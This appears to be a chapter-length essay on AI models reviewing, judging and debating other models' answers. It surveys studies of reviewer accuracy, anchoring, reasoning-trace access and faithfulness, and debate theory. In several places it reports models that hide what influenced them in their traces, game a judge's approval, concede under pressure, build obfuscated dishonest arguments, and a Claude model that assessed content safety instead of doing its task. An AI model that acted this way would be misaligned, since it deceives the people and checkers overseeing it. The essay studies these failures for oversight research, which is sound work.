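How well a model answers questions is a poor guide to how useful it is as a reviewer. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed answers by a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had 786 right.

Haiku-4-5 repaired 98 wrong answers and spoiled 122 right ones, leaving 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 93 and spoiled 66, leaving 813. The two were almost equally good at repairing errors, and GPT-5.4-mini finished 51 ahead because it spoiled fewer right answers. A test that counted only repairs would have ranked Haiku-4-5 first.

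Bui and Mai therefore recommend choosing a reviewer by how accurately it answers after reading a draft, and keeping "no review" among the options. Averaged over four models that wrote drafts, this method gave 79.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 76.8% when reviewers were chosen by their solo scores. For two of the four, keeping the draft unreviewed was better. When they also allowed a reviewer's independent answer to replace the draft, accuracy rose to 80.3%, the same as either of the two models that scored 803 out of 1,000 alone. GPT-5.4-mini's 813 is a case where review beat both models, but by only 10 questions in 1,000.

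Comparing reviewers also shows little about whether either is good enough. In a further test on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, Bui and Mai compared keeping the figure a model had quoted with copying its latest calculation. Rechecking the five reports where these differed proved that the two procedures were right equally often, but rechecking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

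### Selection against review

Two model calls can also produce two independent answers, as in the parallel answers that some products offer, with a program to pick one. Zhang and Shrestha built such a selector for each pair. It is a small statistical program that estimates which answer is more likely to be right without interpreting the text. It uses measurements such as the answers' lengths, whether they agree, and how much probability each model gave to the words it wrote.

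| Use of the two models | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Selector picks between independent answers | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

On average, the selector was more accurate than review in all four subjects, and it was not clearly worse in any pair. However, it was only slightly more accurate than a single call to the stronger model, and it recovered only about 15% of the gain that a perfect choice between the two answers would have produced. A separate judge model that read both answers did better, scoring 4.1 points above the stronger model for an additional 4 to 21 US cents per 1,000 questions.

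Review costs more because the reviewer has to read the first answer as well as write its own. The researchers measured the cost of a call as

cost = parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

Suppose two models of the same size receive a question of 100 tokens and each writes 400. One answer takes 500 tokens of reading and writing, and two independent answers take 1,000. In a review, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, then writes 400 more tokens. This adds 900 tokens, for a total of 1,400, or 2.8 times the total for one answer. Companies usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones. If a written token costs four times as much as a read one, the cost of review in the experiment falls to between 2.0 and 2.2 times that of the stronger model alone, while the selector stays at 1.9.

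The selector has to be trained on questions with known answers. When Zhang and Shrestha replaced it with a rule that always chose the answer from whichever model gave its own answer the higher average probability, accuracy fell to 3.7 points below the stronger model's. A user without known answers also can't tell which model is stronger, so they can't safely use the simplest alternative to review, which is to always take the stronger model's answer.

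Selection suits questions with one short answer. For the report on the cleaning contract, a selector might pick the version that gives 90 days, but it would not point to the amendment, and it could not repair a claim that both versions got wrong. Review can in principle repair such a claim, but it rarely did in the experiments. When the stronger model reviewed, it corrected 2.9% of all questions that both models had got wrong alone, and introduced errors in 1.9% that both had got right.

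### Kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of an answer's author in several ways, which Song (2026) tried to test separately in *When Does a Second Model Help?* The reviewer can have a fresh context, meaning it has not seen the conversation that produced the text. It can also have no memory of earlier review rounds, be outside the author's chain of command, or be a different model. Separately, it may or may not receive the original request, which contains the requirements the text had to meet.

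Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all, ranging from false facts to missing functions. The experiment tested ten kinds of review in 90 sessions each, for a total of 900. A program compared the reviewers' complaints with the list of planted errors.

| What changed | Comparison | F1 |
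|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The author's conversation → a new session | 27.1% → 28.6% |
| Repetition | A new session → a second pass in the old conversation | 28.6% → 21.7% |
| Different model | Claude → GPT-5.4, both without the request | 28.6% → 32.1% |
| Requirements withheld | GPT-5.4 with the request → without it | 32.3% → 32.1% |
| Requirements withheld | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the request → without it | 26.8% → 29.0% |
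| Requirements withheld | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request → without it | 24.0% → 27.0% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from the same model in a new session, and it was worse. Fresh context made almost no difference, and that comparison is confounded because the reviewer in the old conversation could also see the request. The gains from withholding the requirements are untested estimates. For Flash, the gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if crashed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

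Combining reviews from two different models produced a clearer result. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Claude's single review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common, so each caught errors the other missed.

That does not prove that the difference between the models helped. GPT-5.4's one review found as many errors as Claude's two together, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where all sessions succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a gap that chance could explain. The headline result also used Claude's best run. Across the other combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

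The records have problems too. Song has no raw output for the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work, because another Claude session had transcribed the results into files. In one run of 30 sessions, 92% of the complaints appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song could not confirm that they were genuine and excluded the run. Another 14 sessions had failed. In the main run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the matching program searched partly for Korean keywords, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found. Song discloses all of this, but these problems make the comparison more a reason to run a better experiment than a settled result.

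Different models may also raise different false alarms. The reviewers from other companies made 1,995 complaints that matched no planted error, though some may have identified real faults. A keyword search of these complaints found 136 claiming that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. An author allowed to reply could have answered such a complaint by citing the documentation.

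### What the instructions ask for

Experiments with planted errors also show how much a reviewer's instructions matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed sign in an equation to a cited study with its conclusion reversed. Some reviewers received one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, while others received 978 lines of instructions on how to check the mathematics, numbers, citations and general argument.

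| Reviewer | Astrophysics: one sentence → long instructions | Machine learning: one sentence → long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |
| Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |

Given the same one-sentence instruction, the best and worst of the three models differed by about 50 points. Changing only the instructions shifted Claude Code's score by more than 30 points. Claude Code can run programs and fetch papers, and on the astrophysics papers it wrote no scripts with the one-sentence instruction and 21 with the long instructions. Longer instructions are not always better. With a concise version, GPT-5.5 rose to 68.9% in astrophysics but scored only 76.1% in machine learning.

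A model may also skip a check it was instructed to make. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code had access to the cited astrophysics papers but never retrieved one, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers and found 46.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models already knew the literature. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false, but complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Panels of models made most of these judgments, with a human check of detections on one paper.

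More material does not guarantee a closer reading either. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and gave them to two older open models. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. When they saw the figures as well as the text, they gave higher scores and found fewer errors. With the ordinary instructions, one model's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and the other's from 18% to 14%. The apparent prestige of the authors' institutions made no difference.

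These audits measure whether a reviewer notices a fault, but not whether it would overturn a sound claim while correcting the text. The study by Bui and Mai suggests that leaving sound claims alone can matter more than noticing faults. A challenger in a cross-examination needs specific instructions to find errors, but its complaints should not change the answer until someone has tested them.

### Reading the answer without following it

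A challenger has to read the answer to attack it. It could work out the notice period from the contract alone, but it could not know that the report relied on clause 9 or that the report's section on prices cited the amendment. Yet once the challenger has read "30 days" with a plausible explanation, it is more likely to reach the same answer.

Asking a reviewer to think harder is an unreliable way to stop other models' wrong answers from misleading it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models other models' answers and found that unanimous wrong answers did more harm than unanimous right answers did good. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to reflect before revising reliably reduced the harm while preserving the benefit of right answers.

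A more promising remedy is to have the reviewer commit to its own answer before seeing the one under review. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics with a judge model's approval as the reward. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were right. Gozel (2026) reports in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that, in Zhou's tests, a judge that reworked the problem with the answer in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while one that first committed to its own answer and then accepted only matching answers accepted 1.2%. None of the 24 ready-made judge configurations Gozel examined in widely used software committed to an answer first, and nine reworked the problem with the answer in view.

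Gozel then tried the remedy on programming tasks. One model wrote 96 candidate programs per run, in rounds that built on the highest scorers, and half of each score came from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which neither overlap nor touch. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution before scoring, the number of such programs fell to zero both times.

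The same change made matters worse on a second task, interpreting written durations. The number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. Gozel concludes that committing to an answer first anchors the judge to that answer instead of to the candidate. As a precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge solve a few tasks directly and testing its solutions, which cost about 15 pence here. Claude failed the durations task in all three attempts and solved the ranges task in only one of three, so the success on ranges may have involved some luck.

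It also matters when the reviewer commits to its own answer. Gozel's judge wrote its solution before any scoring began. Zhang and Shrestha instead put the question and the other model's answer into one prompt, and told the reviewer not to use that answer until it had stated its own. When only the reviewer had the right answer, it kept that answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the ordinary instructions. Reviewers that committed to a right answer almost never abandoned it (1 case in 144), but many had already copied the other model by the time they committed. A program should therefore withhold the other model's answer until the reviewer has written its own, since an instruction to ignore visible text doesn't work reliably.

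Showing the reviewer its earlier solo answer next to the answerer's helped when the reviewer was the stronger model and did harm when it was the weaker one. On questions that only the reviewer had solved, the final answer was right in nearly 80% of cases, up from 42% after ordinary review. On questions that only the answerer had solved, it was right in 53% to 60%, down from 86%, because reviewers often returned to their own mistakes.

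A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will also reject any correct answer it could not have produced, which makes it useless for checking a more capable model. Nor can it check a long report, which has no single answer to match. In these cases, the reviewer's own answer is more useful as a source of questions. A challenger that had first read the contract and written down a notice period of "90 days" could ask the report's author about a different figure in the report, without assuming that either was right. None of these experiments tested using the reviewer's answer this way.

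*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for errors from the decision about them. One step reads a mathematical solution as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts, and lists as many possible errors as it can. A second step takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. False alarms are acceptable in the first step because it doesn't decide whether the solution is valid.

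Judging one proposed error was easier than judging a whole solution. With the same model, the chance of ranking a bad case as more suspect than a good one rose from 68% to 90%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is imperfect because many proposed errors may be easy to dismiss, but the complete method also rejected more bad solutions. On Putnam competition problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, voting by repeated judges rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions. The two-step method rejected 70.4%, and 89.6% after its second step was trained for the task. Trained reviewers, which Zhang and Shrestha left out, may therefore do considerably better than general-purpose ones.

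A proposed error of this kind is specific enough for an answerer to contest, but in the benchmark tests the second step reached a decision without a reply from the solution's author. Nie and colleagues also used the method on published research papers, whose human authors could respond and confirmed the errors it had found.

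## What a challenger can learn about the first model's reasoning

In most of the review experiments, the reviewer worked from the question and the finished answer. A challenger could receive much more. In the cleaning case, seven kinds of material might help it find the error behind the 30-day figure, and each would expose a different fault.

| What the challenger receives | What it might contain in the cleaning case | Fault it would expose |
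|---|---|---|
| The stated argument | "Clause 9 sets 30 days, and no later document changes it" | A false premise |
| The reasoning trace | A note that the last page mentions 90 days, which the model never returns to | Evidence that the model noticed and dropped |
| Sources, with the passages relied on | Clause 9 and nothing else | A missing source |
| Tool calls and their results | A log in which the file reader returned 14 of the contract's 15 pages | A page that the model never received |
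| Assumptions and rejected alternatives | "Assumed that the original terms still apply" | A premise that nobody tested |
| Confidence | A 55% chance that 30 days is right | A guess worded as a fact |
| A rerun with one input changed | Clause 9 now gives 45 days, but the new report still gives 30 | An answer that did not come from the contract |

The argument, the assumptions and any stated confidence come from the model's own account of its reasoning. The model also chooses which passages to cite, but anyone with the contract can check them. Ordinary software records the tool calls, so the log doesn't depend on what the model writes about them.

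A tool log can distinguish faults that look identical in the report. If the log shows that the file reader returned only 14 of the 15 pages, the model never saw the amendment, and the company has to repair the file reader rather than question the model. If the log shows all 15 pages, the challenger can ask the model why it ignored the amendment.

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, as GPT-4o did in Hao and colleagues' tests, so the company should run both the original and the altered contract several times. If the original gives 30 days in 19 of 20 runs and the version with a new clause 9 gives 45 days in 18 of 20, the model is clearly reading clause 9, and the challenger can concentrate on what the model failed to read.

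A useful measure of confidence is hard to get. The test on authors' ages showed that a model's stated confidence may be unrelated to whether it is right. Another measure is the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, which Zhang and Shrestha's selector used to choose between two answers. But the GPT-6 models don't return these probabilities while reasoning is on, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With those models, a company can still ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

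### What developers release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning traces of the models they host. OpenAI provides developers with a summary on request, according to its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic's newer models return a summary only on request. Google also provides summaries on request, according to a guide that covers Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 but not Gemini 4.

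Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the later Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained why it would hide the model's reasoning trace from users. OpenAI said it might one day want to monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating users. Monitoring works only if the model can write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to look acceptable, but it also did not want users to see a trace without that training. Its other reasons included user experience and competitive advantage, and it acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

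Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse. In an earlier post about visible thinking, it warned that malicious users might study the reasoning to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. The current guide adds a concern about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output to copy that model's abilities. Google gives no reason in its guide.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it writes, including its reasoning trace. OpenAI has released open-weight models called gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that companies hosting them return the raw trace unless a request excludes it. A company can therefore already give its challenger the answerer's trace by choosing an open-weight answerer.

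When the first model is closed, a challenger has limited access to its reasoning. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries of Claude's reasoning, so a mistake in a summary may come from the summariser. The challenger can ask the answerer to set out its internal reasoning in the reply, but several current Claude models may refuse such a request under a category called "reasoning extraction". The challenger would do better to ask for evidence, such as which clause sets the notice period, than for a record of the model's thinking.

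OpenAI lets developers send the trace back in encrypted form so that a model can continue its earlier reasoning in a later turn. The system removes the trace if the developer switches to another family of models or to a less capable model in the same family, so a challenger from another company can't use it. With GPT-6.2 and later, the system also removes the trace if anyone edits the earlier part of the conversation, so a rerun with one line of the contract changed starts without the original reasoning. Some models from the answerer's own family can use the trace, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company are more likely to share mistakes.

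### Whether a trace describes what happened

Even a complete trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a social bias could influence a model's answer while its explanation cited considerations that had mattered less. A challenger who relied on such an explanation would have argued against those considerations rather than the bias.

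In many later tests, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its trace. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025, and the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Someone reading the traces would therefore usually not have learned why an answer changed.

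*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A trace might leave out the professor's note but describe several steps that did affect the answer, which would make it incomplete but not invented. One way to test whether a step mattered is to erase its content from the model itself and see whether the answer changes. The objection is reasonable, but it is little help to a challenger in the cleaning case, where the fault lies in what the model left out.

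The disclosure rates also depend on who reads the traces. The same paper compared two judge models with human readers on whether a trace acknowledged the hint. When the smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, marked a trace as acknowledging the hint, the human readers agreed only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. A weak judge can therefore make models seem to disclose hints more often than they do, because it may count a trace that mentions the hint without admitting that it affected the answer.

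Training is one explanation for the gap between trace and answer. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct final answers and don't check the steps. Chen and colleagues found that this training made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests traces by giving them to a second model, which must follow the written steps exactly, without outside knowledge, and return the answer they lead to or report that it found none. As the title indicates, rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a trace passes this test or that its steps influenced the answer.

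*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews a study in which answers depended more on the written steps when the problem needed heavy computation and when developers had specifically trained the model to reason. Large models without that training tended to answer without relying on their traces. On this evidence, a challenger should learn more from a trace when the model calculates the total cost of ending the cleaning contract than when it reads off a notice period in one step.

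A trace can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which models were supposed to follow a document but overrode it. GPT-4o's traces usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Traces from a Claude Sonnet model read like responsible reasoning, but the model had assessed whether the content was safe instead of doing its task. A reader could notice this only by comparing the trace with the original instruction. Withholding the original request from reviewers made no clear difference in Song's experiment with planted errors, but the request matters more when a challenger reads traces.

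### Asking a model why it gave an answer

An explanation that a model writes after its answer is weaker evidence than a trace. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces the explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer. That computation may draw on whatever led to the answer, or it may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. If the explanation leaves out a known cause, the transcript can't show which of these happened, because the model may have drawn on the cause without naming it. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out.

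Repeating the question may not reveal how the model reasoned. Suppose a challenger opens seven branches of the conversation and asks in each one why the report gave 30 days. If the model confidently gives contradictory accounts, at least one must be wrong, but the challenger can't tell which.

The figure of 30 days may still be right, because a model can read a contract well even if it describes its motives badly. If the model instead gave a different date for the amendment in each branch, the challenger would learn that the model probably doesn't know the date. Questions about the contract are therefore more useful than questions about the model's motives.

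A model's self-criticism is no more reliable than its self-justification. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the model that best diagnosed its own error also made the worst judgments, so a judge who rewarded candour would have trusted the wrong model. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user.

Outsiders have little published information about how faithful current models' reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found in November 2026 that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they measure faithfulness and present the results in different ways. Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports, although it has published separate research on the subject. Newer models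 aren't necessarily easier to monitor. According to eWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Why an unfaithful trace is still useful

A challenger can refute a false step in the answerer's trace whether or not that step caused the answer. Suppose the trace contains the sentence "the amendment concerns prices only", and the challenger quotes the line of the amendment that replaces clause 9. If the answerer relied on that sentence, its answer of 30 days has lost its basis. If it reached 30 days some other way, the answer no longer has a stated basis, and the answerer must supply one or withdraw the claim.

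The judge should not treat the refuted step as proof that the answer is wrong. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that models often combine flawed reasoning with a correct answer, because their training rewards the answer. A model might cite the wrong page of the contract in its trace and still arrive at 90 days. Rejecting every answer with a bad step would throw out correct ones, the same harm that overeager reviewers caused in the earlier experiments.

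Researchers can also test a trace against the model's behaviour without knowing the right answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a trace as a small program. Software extracts the chain of calculations, reruns it with one number in the question changed, and compares the result with the model's answer to the changed question.

For example, suppose the cleaning costs £1,200 a month and the trace works out the cost of a 90-day notice period as

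3 × £1,200 = £3,600

If the price changes to £1,300, the same steps give £3,900. An answer of £3,900 would match the model's trace, while an answer of £4,200 would mean that either the trace is a poor guide to the model's method or the model made a mistake in one of the runs.

A conflict is stronger evidence than agreement, because it shows that the model did something other than what it wrote, at least once. Agreement doesn't show that the model used the method it described, since a different internal method can give the same result. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, which leads to 95, but it reached 95 another way. Agreement also doesn't rule out an error that the trace and the model share. If both use a notice period of one month, the prediction and the answer will both be £1,300, and both will be wrong.

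A trace can be especially useful when the answerer gives in under questioning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers pressed the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. A judge model then read each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer and reported which option the trace had reached.

| Qwen3-32B on one set of questions | Gave up a right answer | Text still reached the right answer when it first did so |
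|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning off | 30.1% | 12.8% |

With reasoning on, the trace and the final answer disagreed in about half of the capitulations (50.7%, with a margin of about 12 points either way). The pattern held on other sets of questions, but not on school mathematics, where the last line of the calculation is the answer. A program could detect this kind of disagreement during a cross-examination and warn the judge that the answerer may have conceded out of deference. It would miss the other half, because in those the trace had also moved away from the right answer.

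In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, by contrast, a model that explicitly reasoned towards following the document almost always followed it. Nobody pressed the models in that study to change their answers. Pressure may therefore cause a model to give an answer that doesn't match its trace. If so, hiding the trace does the most harm when a challenger is asking questions.

### Checkers that read the reasoning

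The best-known evidence for giving checkers the trace comes from research on detecting misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A model that intends to cheat on a task may write down its plan. The advantage may be smaller when the checker is looking for honest mistakes, such as an overlooked amendment, because they involve no such plan. OpenAI can also read its own models' raw traces, which outside checkers can't.

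*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* notes that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging the final answer, because the checker has to verify every intermediate step and the links between them. A checker too weak to judge the answer may therefore gain little from the trace. The trace also gives the checker more of the answerer's text to follow, which could worsen anchoring. In some debate training, developers hide each side's trace from the other.

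Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured which faults checkers find in reasoning they can read. GPT-4V wrote sound explanations of moral judgments about 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short text. The researchers then planted one of three kinds of fault in some of the explanations. An omission removed a necessary premise or step, a contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, and a fabrication added a detail that was not in the picture or text.

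Eight hundred people each read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with a fabrication, 39.4% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the sound ones. Some readers may not have reported an omission because they thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

Readers who missed a planted fault rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, close to the 3.23 given by readers of sound explanations. Those who noticed a fault rated it at 1.99. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious phrases such as "might" and "perhaps", but in 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt". An answerer could therefore reduce a human judge's scrutiny by sounding confident, without changing its argument.

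Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked for the same faults. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of fabrications and 30% to 68% of omissions. When Park and colleagues repeated a check five times on a smaller set, every run caught all the contradictions but missed the same 58% of the omissions. In Litvak's test of peer review, all seven errors that no system found were also omissions.

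Instructions made a large difference. A general prompt found 31% of omissions, and one that described the types of error found 79%, with both raising a false alarm on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt that specifically asked about omissions found 90%, but its false-alarm rate was 50%. To see what these rates mean in use, suppose a checker reads 100 explanations, of which 20 have an omission and 80 are sound:

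| Prompt | Omissions found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6 | 16 | 28% |
| Describes the types of error | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Asks about omissions | 18 | 40 | 31% |

With the third prompt, the checker finds two more omissions than with the second but raises 24 more false alarms. That could be acceptable in a cross-examination, where an answerer can dismiss a false alarm by pointing to the step in question. In a one-way review, the same 40 false alarms might lead to 40 unnecessary changes. Park and colleagues tested neither arrangement. They also give conflicting accounts of which prompt produced the results for the six models, so those results may understate what a well-instructed checker can do.

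The shortage of omission detectors matters because omissions seem to be the most common fault in ordinary explanations. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify explanations that models had written with no planted errors, it identified omissions more often than contradictions or fabrications. The error in the cleaning report is also an omission, and giving a challenger the source may not be enough to reveal it, since the six models could see the picture and still missed what the explanations left out. But once a challenger puts the line of the amendment next to the claim of 30 days, the omission becomes a contradiction, the fault the models found most reliably.

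These explanations were written for readers and addressed questions on which people may reasonably disagree, so they differ from hidden traces about facts. A raw trace is usually longer and less orderly, and it may contain false starts that the model later corrected. A checker would have to distinguish those from errors that remained in the answer.

### Computer-checked proofs

In a computer-checked proof, the author has to write out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step is false or missing. It therefore catches omissions, which people and models find hardest to notice.

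When a program checks a proof, it doesn't matter whether the proof faithfully reflects how the model found it. The proof can be valid even if the model found it by a lucky guess or by a method it couldn't describe. The program's verdict doesn't depend on how plausible or long the argument is. The challenger also doesn't need to question the model, because the proof leaves nothing for the model to explain.

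Ordinary published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader is expected to fill in, and sometimes they leave out more. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. But nobody published a complete treatment of one case, the quasithin groups, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did so in 2004. A proof checker would have rejected the argument without that case.

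A proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Someone could formally prove that the cleaning company may leave on 30 days' notice by assuming that clause 9 sets a 30-day period and that no later document changes it. The checker would accept the proof even though the amendment on the contract's last page makes the second premise false. But the author had to state that premise to complete the proof, so a challenger who read it would know to check the last page for changes.

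## What the theory of debate requires of a challenger

A proof checker tests every step of an argument, but people seldom have time to check every step of a long argument in ordinary language. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the false one 1% of the time, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. If a challenger can point to the false step, the judge needs to check only that one. Theorists of debate have tried to establish when a judge can rely on a challenger to do this.

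### Two debaters and a weak judge

The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The game does not assign sides, and the models may give the same answer.

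In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections until one of them has no useful reply, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. A debater that switches to a new answer halfway through loses.

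The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, but they give a mathematical example in which a weak judge can catch a strong liar. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes the half where her count is wrong.

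| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 3 × 5. For the numbers up to a million, the same procedure takes 20 rounds. The judge's work stays easy, but Bob has to know the right count for every range that Alice divides.

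Irving and colleagues also proved a general result for debates in which the judge is a fast, error-free program instead of a human and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only questions it can compute itself. With a single adviser, it could also settle questions where a right answer comes with a proof it can check quickly.

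They present this as an analogy, since no real model has unlimited computing power. Much of the later theory concerns what happens when the debaters are limited too.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

A debater can escape objections by changing what its words mean from one reply to the next, while each reply sounds reasonable by itself. In the cleaning case, suppose the answerer says that "the contract" allows 30 days' notice. If the challenger cites the amendment, the answerer can say it meant only the original document. If the challenger then objects that the original document alone doesn't determine when the company may leave, the answerer can say it meant everything the parties had signed.

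To prevent this, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to debate in *Writeup* (2020). The challenger may question a copy of the answerer that has not seen the later part of the debate. It could ask the copy whether "the contract" includes amendments. The copy has no information about which reply will help, so it can't fit its definition to the objection. If its reply differs from the answerer's later definition, the judge can see that the meaning has changed.

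This is narrower than cross-examination in court. A program only has to delete the later messages and ask again.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes problems whose proofs are far too long to write out in a debate. The challenger can ask separate copies of a debater about different lines of such a proof, and their replies must be consistent. But copies that share a sincere mistake will also give consistent replies, as ChatGPT did when it wrongly said that an octahedron has eight corners.

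### Flaws that nobody can find

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem that cross-examination does not solve. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. They had no fix for it, according to the summary reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*.

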